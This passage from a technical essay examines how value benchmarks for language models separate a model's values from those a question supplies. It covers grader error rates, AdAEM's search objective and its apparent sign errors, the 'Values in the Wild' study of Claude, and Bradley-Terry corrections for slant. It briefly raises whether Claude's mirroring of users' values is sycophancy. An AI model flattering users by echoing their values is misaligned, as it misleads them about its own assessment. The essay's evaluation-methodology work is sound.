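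GPT-4o's reported accuracy as a grader is about 93% on text like AdAEM's and about 87% on text from other datasets. Duan and colleagues do not name the metric they used for these figures. The 93% comes from 1,920 cases that other language models labelled using the same prompt. The researchers selected cases using the models' confidence and votes, then checked the labels by hand. This filtering probably removed many of the hard cases, so 93% may be too high.

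When a value is rare, a grader with 93% accuracy can also be wrong in a large share of the cases where it marks that value as present. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 reasons reflect tradition, and the grader mislabels 7% of those 100 and 7% of the other 900. It correctly labels 93 reasons as reflecting tradition, but also gives that label to 63 that don't. About 40% of its "tradition" labels (63 out of 156) are then wrong.

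Combining the three reasons by OR makes this worse, since one false "yes" is enough to assign the label. If the errors are independent and the error rate is 7%, an answer with no trace of tradition still gets the label with probability 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. With a 13% error rate, the probability is 34%. These figures exclude the problem in the promotions example, where the grader could correctly identify every value a text reflects and still credit the model with a value it rejects.

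### Mention and endorsement

One way to avoid that problem is to label relevance and direction separately. Annotators for *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) first ranked sentences by how far they expressed a value, ignoring the writer's stance. Their guidelines read, "Even if a sentence violates the value, it still expresses it." They separately labelled whether a sentence supported or violated the value. By this definition, the remark about promotions does express achievement, with a negative stance.

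Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, automated this distinction. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), has a language model split a text into short statements of its author's views, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities". A second model, ValueLlama, which they trained for the purpose, then judges whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports the value, opposes it or could go either way. If the statement is relevant and has a clear direction, its score is

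w = p(support) − p(oppose)

The score for the whole text is the average over its statements, excluding those that are irrelevant or could go either way. If ValueLlama gave the remark about promotions a 5% chance of supporting achievement and an 85% chance of opposing it, the remark's score would be 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.80, whereas AdAEM would label it 1.

On 200 test statements, ValueLlama classified relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. The statements came from psychological questionnaires, which are written to express a single value clearly. Of the 200 statements, 146 supported their value, so a classifier that always answered "support" would have got 73% of the directions right.

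GPV also depends on splitting the text correctly. Four annotators checked 88 statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from blogs, and on average they judged that about 90% expressed a value and described the author accurately. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a blogger calls a deskmate friendly. An older method that counts words from a dictionary wrongly attributes the value behind "friendly" to the blogger, but GPV does not. Chatbot answers are probably harder to split than blogs, because a chatbot often restates the user's argument before disagreeing with it, and the splitter has to separate the user's views from the chatbot's.

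*CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) focuses more on graders that must handle changing definitions of values and many ways of expressing them. According to Yao and colleagues, who use CLAVE in their own benchmark, large commercial models are biased towards common values, while small models trained for the task handle unfamiliar wording poorly. CLAVE therefore uses a large model to summarise the value it finds in a text in a phrase such as "Encourage human to succeed", and a small trained model to match that phrase to a value, here achievement.

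Yao, Yi and Xie compared more than 15 graders on over 13,000 labelled examples covering three systems of values, and concluded that CLAVE's combination of models gave the best balance. CLAVE looks better for an evaluator who often changes the list of values. GPV is better when the main worry is counting values that a model only discusses, because it gives a negative score to text that opposes a value. An evaluator can run either classifier on the question as well as the answer, but GPV's splitting step may not suit questions, which often imply values without stating anyone's view.

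### How far people agree on the labels

Researchers usually judge a classifier by comparing it with people, who often disagree with each other. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators labelled 1,000 short Russian texts, choosing the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each. Two of them labelled each text independently, and they chose the same value 62.4% of the time. Choosing a single main value is harder than saying whether a value is present, and neighbouring values such as achievement and power are easy to confuse. Still, a classifier that chooses one value per text can match at most one of the two annotators on the 37.6% of texts where they disagreed.

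Percentages of agreement can also make a labelling task look easier than it is. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators judged whether values, rights and duties were relevant to a situation, and any two of them agreed 90.3% of the time. But Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance alone would therefore produce about 90% agreement, presumably because the annotators called nearly everything relevant. Agreement on direction was slightly lower, at 86.0%, but its kappa was much higher, at 0.345.

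People are also more likely to accept a label they are shown than to produce the same label themselves. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), two reviewers checked a classifier's labels on 1,119 sentences of medical advice, and each accepted about 86% of the labels. They did not look for values that the classifier had missed. The errors included value labels on routine follow-up plans, clinical facts and prognoses. Such errors inflate the count of expressed values, and they do so more for models that write longer answers.

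### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the largest attempt to label the values on both sides of a conversation. The study started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and described each side's values in a few words, without a fixed list. It found 2,483 different values in the users' messages and 3,307 in Claude's. Those 3,307 values were the starting point for the slanted scenarios in the previous section.

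Huang and colleagues counted a user's value only if the user stated it outright, to protect privacy, but they counted Claude's values whether Claude stated them or only showed them in its choices. Partly as a result, they recorded an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users, and they recorded no user value in 54.9% of conversations. When they counted only the values that Claude stated outright, the share of conversations with "helpfulness" fell from 23.4% to 2.5%, and the share with "professionalism" fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

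To measure mirroring, the researchers took a second sample, with 641,900 subjective conversations, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify how Claude had responded to the user's values. They counted a value as mirrored if it appeared in both the user's messages and Claude's responses.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Mirroring rate |
|---|---|
| Support, strong or mild | 20.1% |
| Reframing (accepting the concern but offering another perspective) | 15.3% |
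| Mild resistance | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 1.2% |

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. "Strong support" means that Claude reinforced the user's values, so those responses should show more overlap. The grader's first instruction for finding Claude's values was also to look for places where Claude endorses the user's values. However, counting only identical values probably makes the rates too low, since a user's "honesty" and Claude's "transparency" would not count as a match.

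These rates also can't show that the users' values caused Claude's. Suppose a model expresses honesty in 60% of its conversations, whatever the user says. It will appear to mirror users in 60% of the conversations where they express honesty, even though their values had no effect. An evaluator would at least have to compare this with the rate among users who don't express honesty, which for this model is also 60%.

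Claude expressed professionalism in 69.1% of conversations where the user expressed it, compared with 22.9% of all conversations, which suggests that the match is more than coincidence. But the task could explain the difference. Somebody who wants a cover letter is likely to mention professionalism, and a good cover letter sounds professional even if the user never mentions it.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first. They leave open whether the mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. Settling this would require an experiment that changes only the user's stated values, as in the paired questions of the previous section.

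Writing tasks raise the problem of endorsement again. When Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, the grader may list "religious devotion" among Claude's values. Huang and colleagues note that devotion guides the text, but that it's unclear whether Claude can be said to hold the value. They also found that the grader tended to over-report strong support when Claude wrote persuasive text for a user.

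Six reviewers checked the labels for 80 conversations and agreed with 98.8% of those for Claude's values and 93.8% of those for the users'. These reviewers, too, were checking existing labels. The researchers did not test whether the reviewers agreed with each other. A Claude model was also grading other Claude models, which may have biased it towards finding helpfulness.

### Why deleting the shared values fails

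An obvious way to correct the score is to delete from the answer's labels every value that also appears in the question's. In the example at the start of this section, this would remove achievement and leave security. None of the remaining values could have come from the question.

A model may hold a value that the question also raises. Claude, for example, expresses professionalism even when users don't bring it up. About half of the conversations in which it did so were with users who had expressed no values at all. Deleting values that appear in both the question and the answer would keep professionalism in those conversations but remove it where the user had mentioned it, so Claude's score would depend on how often its users talk about professionalism.

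The three idealised responders illustrate how much damage the deletion can do. The figures are again invented, and give the share of answers that favour achievement. Suppose the classifier finds achievement in the ambitious question but only benevolence in the weary one, which mentions families.

| Responder | Ambitious question, before and after deletion | Weary question, before and after deletion | Average before | Average after |
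|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.8 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mirroring | 0.8 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Contrarian | 0.2 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The constant responder's score drops by half, although the question never influenced its answers. It now has the same score as the contrarian, whose answers depend entirely on the question. The mirroring responder seems to place little value on achievement, though it has no leaning either way. If the classifier also found achievement in the weary question, because of the words "higher pay", all three would score zero.

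Subtracting scores instead of deleting labels has the same flaw. If the question scores 0.8 for achievement and the answer also scores 0.8, the difference is 0 whether the model copied the question or would have said the same thing anyway. The labels for a single exchange don't show how the model would have answered if the question had not favoured achievement.

The question's labels are more useful for sorting the answers. The evaluator can compare how often a model favours achievement when the question contains that value and when it doesn't. This distinguishes a model that favours achievement whatever the question from one that mirrors the question's values. Both groups of questions have to be about the same topic, or a difference in topic will look like mirroring.

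## Choosing questions with a penalty for values the question supplies

An evaluator can also use the question's labels earlier, when choosing which questions to ask. If a question brings up achievement and every model answers in terms of achievement, the evaluator can replace it with one whose answers don't just repeat the values it brings up. AdAEM, whose labelling step was described in the previous section, uses this idea in an automatic search for questions. Duan and colleagues posted the first version in May 2025 and presented the final one in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

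The method is meant to find questions on which models express different values. DeepSeek and GPT-4 both support buying better firefighting equipment for reasons of security, so their answers on that topic don't help anyone choose between them. The values in the answers should also be separate from those in the question, because otherwise the result would be "dominated by the underlying value distribution of questions".

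### The objective

Choosing test questions by how much they reveal is an old idea. *Raising the Bar* (2024), which presents an earlier adaptive test of models' values, gives the usual rule for questions with a right answer. The rule is to pick the question with the highest c²p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model answers correctly and c is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that a model gets right half the time scores 0.25c², and one that it gets right 95% of the time scores about 0.05c². The overwork question has no right answer, so AdAEM looks for disagreement between models instead.

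In slightly simplified notation, Duan and colleagues define the best question as

x* = argmax_x { JSD_α[p₁(v | x), …, p_K(v | x)] + β Σᵢ JS[p̂(v | x), pᵢ(v | x)] }

- x is a question, and x* is the one that makes the expression in braces largest.
- v stands for the values, and pᵢ(v | x) is how model i's answers to x are distributed over them.
- p̂(v | x) is the distribution of values in the question itself.
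- K is the number of models, and α is a list of weights that set how much each model counts.
- JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and JSD_α is its extension to K weighted distributions.
- β sets the importance of the second part relative to the first.

The first part is large when the models express different values from one another. The second is large when the models' values differ from the question's. For the search itself, they turn this into a second formula:

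x* = argmax_x Σᵢ { αᵢ KL[pᵢ(v | x) ‖ p_M(v | x)] + (β/2) Σ_v |p̂(v | x) − pᵢ(v | x)| }

Here p_M is the weighted average of the models' distributions, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL[p ‖ q] = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)). It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as p puts more weight where q puts little. The KL part is the informativeness term, and the part with β is the disentanglement term.

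Suppose two models are weighted equally and there are two values, achievement and security. Model A's answers have the distribution (0.8, 0.2) and model B's have (0.2, 0.8), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). With logarithms to base 2, A's divergence from the average is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.278 bits. B's is the same, so the informativeness of the question is 0.278 bits. If both models' answers had the distribution (0.8, 0.2), the informativeness would be zero.

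The disentanglement term uses half the sum of the absolute differences between the question and the answer on each value. If the question's values are (0.5, 0.5), this half-distance for model A is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

Duan and colleagues justify replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with this half-distance by stating that the half-distance is a lower bound on the divergence. By the standard inequality, it is an upper bound. For example, for a question with (0.8, 0.2) and an answer with (0.2, 0.8), the half-distance is 0.6 and the divergence is 0.278 bits. The mistake does limited harm, because half the square of the half-distance, in units of natural logarithms, is a true lower bound (about 0.26 bits here) and increases with the half-distance.

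The replacement changes the balance between the two terms. If the question has (0.55, 0.45) and the answer has (0.45, 0.55), the divergence is 0.007 bits while the half-distance is 0.1, about 14 times as much. Small differences from the question therefore count far more in the second formula than in the first. The α weights also average informativeness over the models, while the disentanglement term is a sum over them. With four equally weighted models, informativeness cannot exceed 2 bits, but disentanglement can reach 4 when β is 1.

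### How the search works

Nobody can try every possible question, so the method improves the answers and the question in turns, much as the EM algorithm in statistics alternates between two unknowns. In the first step the question stays fixed, and the procedure samples answers from each model and keeps those with the highest value of

log pᵢ(v | y) + log pᵢ(y) − log p_M(v | y) − log p_M(y)

The first two terms favour an answer y that clearly expresses the model's values and that the model would naturally give to this question. The other two penalise an answer that the models as a group would give, or that would express the same values whichever model gave it. Together, the four terms favour answers that are typical of only one model.

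The second step keeps the answers fixed and changes the question. A new wording scores well if the model would still give its earlier answer but the group would not. This step also adds the disentanglement term to the score as a form of regularisation, meaning a bonus or penalty that affects which questions the search selects.

The probabilities that these formulas need are rarely available for commercial models, so Duan and colleagues substitute value classifiers and measures of text similarity. They also use one answer per model instead of many samples, because repeated answers hardly differed. On 800 questions, repeated answers from DeepSeek-V3 had an average text similarity of 0.95 and a value-label overlap of 0.86.

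A language model rewrites the question. It receives the question, each model's main points, the values in those points and the current reward, and suggests improvements. It then gets a second prompt to apply these without making the question longer. This repeats as long as the reward rises by more than 0.5. The first prompt lists relevance, good sense and controversy as examples of what to improve. It doesn't mention even-handed wording or the question's own values, so the disentanglement term can affect the rewriting only through the reward, which is a single number.

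New questions also begin on one side of an issue. A model finds a new fact about the topic, such as a law or a historical event, writes an argument of fewer than 20 words, and turns it into a yes-or-no question. The starting topics were converted in a similar way. "Foster care brings more harm than good" became "Does foster care bring more harm than good?", which still presents the case against foster care. Comparing the answers with those to a matching question about whether foster care does more good than harm would show how much the wording matters, but the procedure doesn't produce opposed pairs.

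To decide which topic to work on next, the search uses a method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each topic i gets the index

Qᵢ + √(2 ln B / Cᵢ)

where Qᵢ is the average score of the questions found so far on that topic, Cᵢ is how many times the search has visited it, and B is the total number of rounds. The search picks the topic with the highest index. With B = 1,500, a topic with an average score of 6 after 16 visits has an index of 6 + 0.96 = 6.96. A topic with an average score of 4 after one visit has 4 + 3.82 = 7.82, so the search goes there, because it knows little about that topic yet.

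The main settings for the published set of questions were as follows.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting questions | 1,535 (704 from a collection of arguments, 831 from psychological questionnaires) |
| Rounds of search (B) | 1,500 |
| New questions per round | 3 |
| Weight of the disentanglement term (β) | 1 |
| Models used to refine questions | 4, mostly small |
| Models used for the final scoring of questions | 9 (the same 4 and 5 stronger ones) |
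| Final questions | 12,310 |
| Models evaluated | 16 |

The detailed version of the algorithm tries every topic once before it returns to any, so a single run of 1,500 rounds over 1,535 topics would never repeat a topic. But Duan and colleagues report that the search concentrated on fewer topics as it went on, so their runs probably differed from the printed procedure. They also ran the search several times, adding o1 and o3-mini to write questions, to reach the final number.

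The choice of models influences what the questions are about. Questions from GLM-4, a Chinese model, mentioned the United States, the European Union and China less often than those from the other models, and questions from Mistral-Large didn't mention Australia at all. GPT models with more recent training data produced questions about more recent events, such as German protests against sending arms to Ukraine. This helps keep a test up to date, but a new panel of models would also change the mix of topics, which affects the value scores.

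### Distance from the question and independence from it

The disentanglement term rewards distance between the question's values and the answer's. To separate a model's values from the question's, however, the evaluator needs to know whether the answer's values stay the same when the question's change.

The three idealised responders show how much these can differ. The original question has the values (0.8, 0.2), again listing achievement before security, and a reversed version has (0.2, 0.8). The constant responder has the values (0.8, 0.2) for both versions.

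| Responder | Answer to (0.8, 0.2) | Half-distance | Answer to (0.2, 0.8) | Half-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Mirroring | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 |
| Contrarian | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 |

The contrarian has the largest total distance, although the question completely determines its answers. Only the constant responder's answers are independent of the question, and its distance is 0 or 0.6 depending on whether the values in the question match those in its answer.

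These distances score questions, so they affect which questions the search keeps but don't directly raise or lower any model's result. If the constant responder is on the panel, the term favours the version that leans towards security, where the responder's preference for achievement stands out. This is useful up to a point, because an answer full of achievement is not an echo of a question about security, and the constant and mirroring responders, which gave identical answers to the first version, give different answers to this one.

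On the reversed version, though, the constant responder gives the same answer as the contrarian, so the term replaces one ambiguity with another. This is probably an improvement, since real models seem to mirror the question's values much more often than they contradict them, as in the OpenAI tests described earlier.

The mirroring responder's own score is still wrong, because it answers the question about security in terms of security and the evaluation records security as its value. AdAEM has no later step that compares the answer with the question and removes values the answer merely repeats. For a model that mirrors everything, the half-distance is zero on every question, so that model's contribution to the term doesn't affect which questions the search prefers.

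The derivation contains another expression with the same name and a purpose closer to independence:

log pᵢ(v | y, x) − log pᵢ(v | x)

The penalized score measures how much more probable a value becomes once the evaluator has read the answer. If achievement was 20% likely given only the question and is 90% likely given the answer too, the score is log₂(0.9/0.2) = 2.17 bits. If the question alone already made achievement 80% likely, the same rise to 90% scores only 0.17 bits, because the answer mostly confirms what the question made predictable.

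Because pᵢ(v | x) describes a particular model, it already includes that model's own leaning. For a constant responder that expresses achievement in nearly every answer, this probability is near 1 before it answers, whatever the question. Its difference is therefore close to zero, as it is for a mirroring responder asked about achievement. The expression penalises predictability, whether the model is predictable because it copies the question or because it has firm values.

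### A plus sign in one place and a minus sign in another

The objective adds the distance from the question, so a larger distance makes a question better. In the appendix on implementation, Duan and colleagues work with sets of value labels in place of probabilities, and the sign changes:

R = R_VC + R_VD + R_OD − ½ R_Dis, where R_Dis = |V_opinion − V_question|

R_VC rewards answers that express many values, R_VD rewards differences between the models' values, and R_OD rewards differences between the texts of their answers. In standard set notation, R_Dis is the number of values that are in the answer but not in the question. These are the values that would remain after deleting the shared ones, as in the previous section, but R_Dis uses their number to score the question and does not change the model's labels.

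If a question is labelled achievement and power, an answer with the same two labels has R_Dis = 0 and loses no points, while an answer labelled achievement, security and benevolence has R_Dis = 2 and loses 1 point. As printed, the reward therefore favours questions whose values models repeat in their answers. This contradicts the objective and the term's purpose as stated in the appendix, "to mitigate the influence of the question's values".

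The most likely explanation seems to be a misprint, though the program may compute R_Dis as an overlap, in which case subtracting it would be correct. The same passage contains another misprint. Its formula for the difference between two models' values divides the number of values in either set by min(|V₁ ∩ V₂|, 1). This divides by zero when the models have no values in common, which is the case that should earn the highest reward. The intended function was presumably max.

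It is certain that the two formulas in the first version conflict and that the inequality is reversed. Duan and colleagues released their code and questions with the final version, whose abstract doesn't mention the disentanglement term. It is unconfirmed whether the final paper corrects either error, or whether the released code adds or subtracts the distance. Evaluators who plan to reuse the code should check that sign first.

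The sign of the last term may matter less than it appears to, because the term is small compared with the others. Suppose four models each express security plus one value of their own. Every pair of models then has three values between them and one in common, which gives a difference of 3. R_VD sums this over 12 ordered pairs, for a total of 36. Each answer has two values, so half of R_Dis is at most 1 per model, or 4 if the program sums it over all four. With these weights, the search would mostly look for differences between models, whichever sign the last term has.

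### Ranking models against each other

AdAEM also reduces the question's influence by reporting only relative scores, which come from the TrueSkill contests between models described in the previous section. TrueSkill describes each model's strength on a value by a bell curve with a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. Model i's final score is its average chance of beating the other models, and its chance against a single rival j is

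Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(2(b₀² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)) )

Φ converts its argument into a probability using the normal distribution. The constant b₀ allows for luck in a single contest (Duan and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the β above). If two models' means are 6 points apart, b₀ is 4 and each σ is 1, the denominator is √36 = 6, so the stronger model wins with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

The benefit of comparing models on the same question is easiest to see with the simple formula from the start. Let model i's tendency to express a value be mᵢ + bᵢ·s + c, with position m, pull b and slant s as before, and with c for an effect that the question has on every model alike. The difference between two models is

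(mᵢ − mⱼ) + (bᵢ − bⱼ)·s

The shared effect c cancels out, so if a question about careers makes every model 20 points more likely to mention achievement, the ranking barely changes. The slant also cancels out if the two models follow it equally, since bᵢ − bⱼ is then zero. This is an advantage over averaging absolute scores, unless the value becomes so common that every model expresses it and the question no longer distinguishes them.

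A difference in how strongly the models mirror the question does not cancel. Suppose two models both have m = 0.5, but the first has b = 0.1 and the second has b = 0.3. On a question slanted towards achievement (s = +1), they express achievement in 60% and 80% of their answers. If their answers vary independently, only the second model expresses it in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of contests, and only the first in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The second model therefore wins 73% of the contests that have a winner, although both models favour achievement equally. Questions with the opposite slant would reverse the result, so it would even out over a set of questions balanced on each value. The disentanglement term doesn't create that balance, because it compares each question with the models' answers and not with the other questions.

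The informativeness term can even make the problem worse, because a search for disagreement finds differences in mirroring as readily as differences in values. Suppose the panel contains only the constant and mirroring responders from the table above. On the question that favours achievement, both answer (0.8, 0.2), so both terms are zero. On the reversed question they give opposite answers, so informativeness is 0.278 and the half-distances add 0.6. The search therefore picks the reversed question. In the resulting ranking, the constant responder appears to favour achievement and the mirroring responder appears to favour security, although the mirroring responder has no preference.

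AdAEM succeeds at separating models. Duan and colleagues compared it with three existing questionnaires on four models from the United States, France and China. The questionnaires gave the models similar profiles, while AdAEM's profiles differed clearly. In one questionnaire, for example, GLM-4 and GPT-4 placed equal weight on hedonism. But the four models were also among those used to score candidate questions, and the search kept the questions on which the scoring models disagreed. A fairer comparison would use models that had no part in choosing the questions.

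Some patterns in the ranking of all 16 models, which date from 2024 and January 2025, are harder to explain by selection alone. Models from the same family tended towards similar values, and larger Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, gave more priority to tradition and universalism. Reasoning models differed from ordinary chat models, with o3-mini higher than others on self-direction and stimulation. Models in a family may share values, but they also share training methods that could make them mirror a question's values to a similar degree, so either could explain the patterns.

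### Reliability and the priming test

To test reliability, Duan and colleagues split the questions at random into five parts and scored the models on each. Cronbach's α, which measures how consistently the parts rank the models, was 0.90. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.28. If the five parts vary about equally, α = 5r/(1 + 4r), where r is the average correlation between two parts, so an α of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. That is decent agreement, but not especially high for parts with about 2,460 questions each.

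A random split also gives every part roughly the same mixture of topics and slants. If the questions lean towards achievement on average, each fifth will too, so a mirroring model will look equally ambitious in all five and should score high on consistency. Duan and colleagues' own comparison by topic suggests that the results depend on topic, although they conclude that neither the form nor the topic of the questions affects them. GLM-4 gave little weight to security on questions about technology but prioritised it on questions about philosophy and belief, and every model they compared changed noticeably between the two topics.

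Their main validity test uses priming. They told o3-mini in its system prompt that it was designed to reflect a particular value, then reran the evaluation, once for each of the ten values. The scores are percentage chances of beating the other models, rounded here to whole numbers. The last two columns give the average scores under the instruction for values in the same group on Schwartz's circle and for values in the opposing group.

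| Value named in the instruction | Score without instruction | Score with instruction | Same group | Opposing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 88 | 100 | 99 | 44 |
| Stimulation | 100 | 100 | 99 | 53 |
| Hedonism | 77 | 99 | 72 | 35 |
| Achievement | 88 | 100 | 92 | 26 |
| Power | 76 | 100 | 86 | 18 |
| Security | 41 | 93 | 83 | 36 |
| Conformity | 69 | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| Tradition | 98 | 95 | 71 | 43 |
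| Benevolence | 73 | 99 | 91 | 56 |
| Universalism | 54 | 100 | 85 | 59 |

On average, the score for the named value rose from 76.46 to 98.62. Scores for values in the same group rose from 76.09 to 85.22, and scores for opposing values fell from 76.10 to 40.63. All three changes were statistically significant. Tradition was the only value whose score didn't rise when the instruction named it. It started at 98.38, so it had almost no room to rise, and its fall to 95.10 may be noise.

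The test shows that the classifier and the ranking detect changes in what a model expresses. The fall in opposing values is good evidence that the scores don't just count value words of every kind. The format may cause part of that fall, because a model that can make only three points and uses them all on power has none left for universalism. The rise in neighbouring values fits Schwartz's theory, but a grader that confuses power with achievement would also produce some of it.

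The test doesn't show that the evaluation excludes values supplied by the prompt. The instruction is part of the prompt, and one sentence of it moved o3-mini's security score from 41 to 93. The score arguably should move, because the instruction changes the model under test, but an evaluation that picked up every value in the prompt, including the question's, would also pass. A question that only mentions security should have a weaker effect than an instruction to reflect it, but showing that it has none would require keeping the instructions fixed and reversing the question.

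The scores without any instruction are another reason for caution. For any one value, the chances of winning average 50% across the models, because one model's win is another's loss. Yet o3-mini is above 50% on nine of the ten values, and near the top on both stimulation and tradition, which belong to opposing groups in Schwartz's circle. Perhaps it expresses more values per answer than the other models. The published scores can't rule out that it instead mirrors the question strongly, talking about tradition when the question raises tradition and about novelty when the question raises novelty.

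Duan and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict answers to new questions. One was whether progressive teaching in primary schools could "risk undermining time-tested practices" that have ensured stability and cultural continuity. o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B took different stances, consistent with their tradition scores of 98.8 and 49.06. But the question's wording praises tradition, so a model that got a high tradition score by mirroring the values in questions could be expected to side with tradition again.

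A direct test of the disentanglement term would run the search with β = 0 and with β = 1, and compare how often the values in each set of questions reappear in the answers. The first version reports no run without the term, and whether the final version adds one is unconfirmed. The human evaluation doesn't address the issue either, because the raters did not judge whether the wording of the questions favoured one side. Two graduate students with backgrounds in social science scored 50 AdAEM questions and 50 general ones from 1 to 3. They rated AdAEM's questions as slightly more reasonable (2.85 against 2.67), more controversial (2.47 against 1.88) and better at drawing out values (2.46 against 1.87).

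## Correcting the scores with a term for the question's slant

Unlike AdAEM's penalty, which changes which questions an evaluator asks, a statistical correction keeps the same questions. The evaluator records which way each question leans, then fits a statistical model that estimates together how strongly the language model holds each value and how much the slant affects its answers. This extends the half-sum and half-difference calculation for opposed pairs to thousands of questions involving many values.

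### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per item. The items can be chess players or chatbots. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses the model to place texts on a scale, such as how negative a political advertisement is. Each item has a positive strength α, and the probability that A beats B is

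P(A beats B) = α_A / (α_A + α_B)

If achievement has a strength of 4 and security has a strength of 1, achievement wins 4/5 of their contests, or 80%. The odds are 4 to 1. Taking natural logarithms and writing θ for ln α turns the ratio into a difference:

log-odds(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B

The log-odds here are ln 4 = 1.39. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of winning, and negative log-odds mean that B is more likely to win. Only differences between the θs affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every θ leaves the predictions the same.

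The model can also estimate how often one value would beat another when the two were never compared directly. If achievement beats security 80% of the time and security beats tradition 80% of the time, the two log-odds add up to 2.77, so the model predicts that achievement will beat tradition 94% of the time.

This method compares values with each other, with a separate fit for each language model. AdAEM instead uses TrueSkill to compare models on a single value. Each question sets two values against each other, a grader scores the answer on both, and the value with the higher score wins. The fit ignores the margin, so an answer that scores 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing counts the same as one that scores 6 and 0.

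### Adding the slant

If a question's wording favours achievement, a win for achievement is weaker evidence about the model. The natural correction is one more term:

log-odds(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + γs

The slant s is +1 if the question favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it is neutral. The new number γ is how much the slant shifts the log-odds.

Tim uses a correction of this kind in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, an Alignment Forum post that describes a bias term for questions whose phrasing favours one of the two values. It gives no equation and mentions no penalty, so the formula above is the most natural reading of the post's description, and the code may differ.

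Suppose a model's answers favour value A in 80% of contests when the question favours A, and in 50% when the question favours B. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so

θ_A − θ_B + γ = 1.39
θ_A − θ_B − γ = 0

Adding the equations gives θ_A − θ_B = 0.69, and subtracting them gives γ = 0.69. For a neutral question, s is 0 and the log-odds are 0.69, so the model should favour A 67% of the time. The plain average of 80% and 50% is slightly different, at 65%, because the same change in log-odds changes a percentage less when it is near 0% or 100%.

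This property partly solves a problem with the half-sum, which understates the pull when a model is already near the top of the scale. If θ_A − θ_B is 3, A wins 95% of neutral contests, and a pull of 0.69 in A's favour raises this only to 98%. The formula accounts for this, so the small change doesn't lower its estimate of the pull. It still fails for a value that wins every contest, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

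Here is the same calculation for the three idealised responders.

| Responder | A's wins when the question favours A | A's wins when it favours B | θ_A − θ_B | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Mirroring | 80% | 20% | 0 | 1.39 |
| Contrarian | 20% | 80% | 0 | −1.39 |

When the evaluator fits each language model separately, γ is useful in itself because it measures how strongly that model mirrors the question. Tim's post reports the value rankings but not the estimates of γ.

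With many values, a computer looks for the θs and γ that make the observed results most probable. It adjusts each θ until the value's expected number of wins matches its actual number. Suppose two values are equally strong and γ is 0.69. The value the question favours should win 67% of the time, so a win for it is 0.33 more than expected, and a win for the other value is 0.67 more than expected. A win against the slant therefore pushes a value's θ up twice as strongly as a win with it.

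The estimates are not accurate to two decimals. Even if the formula is right, with 100 questions for each slant in the example, the 95% interval for the neutral figure runs from about 59% to 73%. Neutral questions give a partial check on the formula. If the figure measured on them is well outside that range, the two slants are probably unequal in strength, so a single γ with s = ±1 doesn't describe them.

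### When every question leans the same way

Now suppose that every question favours A, and A wins 80% of the time. As with the single slanted question at the start, this gives one equation, θ_A − θ_B + γ = 1.39, for two unknowns, the preference θ_A − θ_B and the pull γ. The data therefore don't identify the two separately.

The software will usually print an answer anyway, because most programs add a penalty for large parameter values. A common choice is the sum of squares, here θ_A² + θ_B² + γ². A vanishingly small penalty doesn't worsen the fit and only determines which of the equally good solutions the program reports. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is θ_A = 0.46, θ_B = −0.46 and γ = 0.46, so the program reports a preference of 0.92 and a pull of 0.46.

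These numbers come from the penalty. The preference gets two thirds of the total because it is spread over two parameters, and squaring penalizes two small numbers less than one large one. Weighting γ² differently from the other two squares changes the split.

| Weight of γ² in the penalty | θ_A − θ_B | γ | Estimate for a neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.16 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 72% |
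| 10 | 1.32 | 0.07 | 79% |

All three rows predict exactly the 80% that the evaluator observed, so the data can't show which is right.

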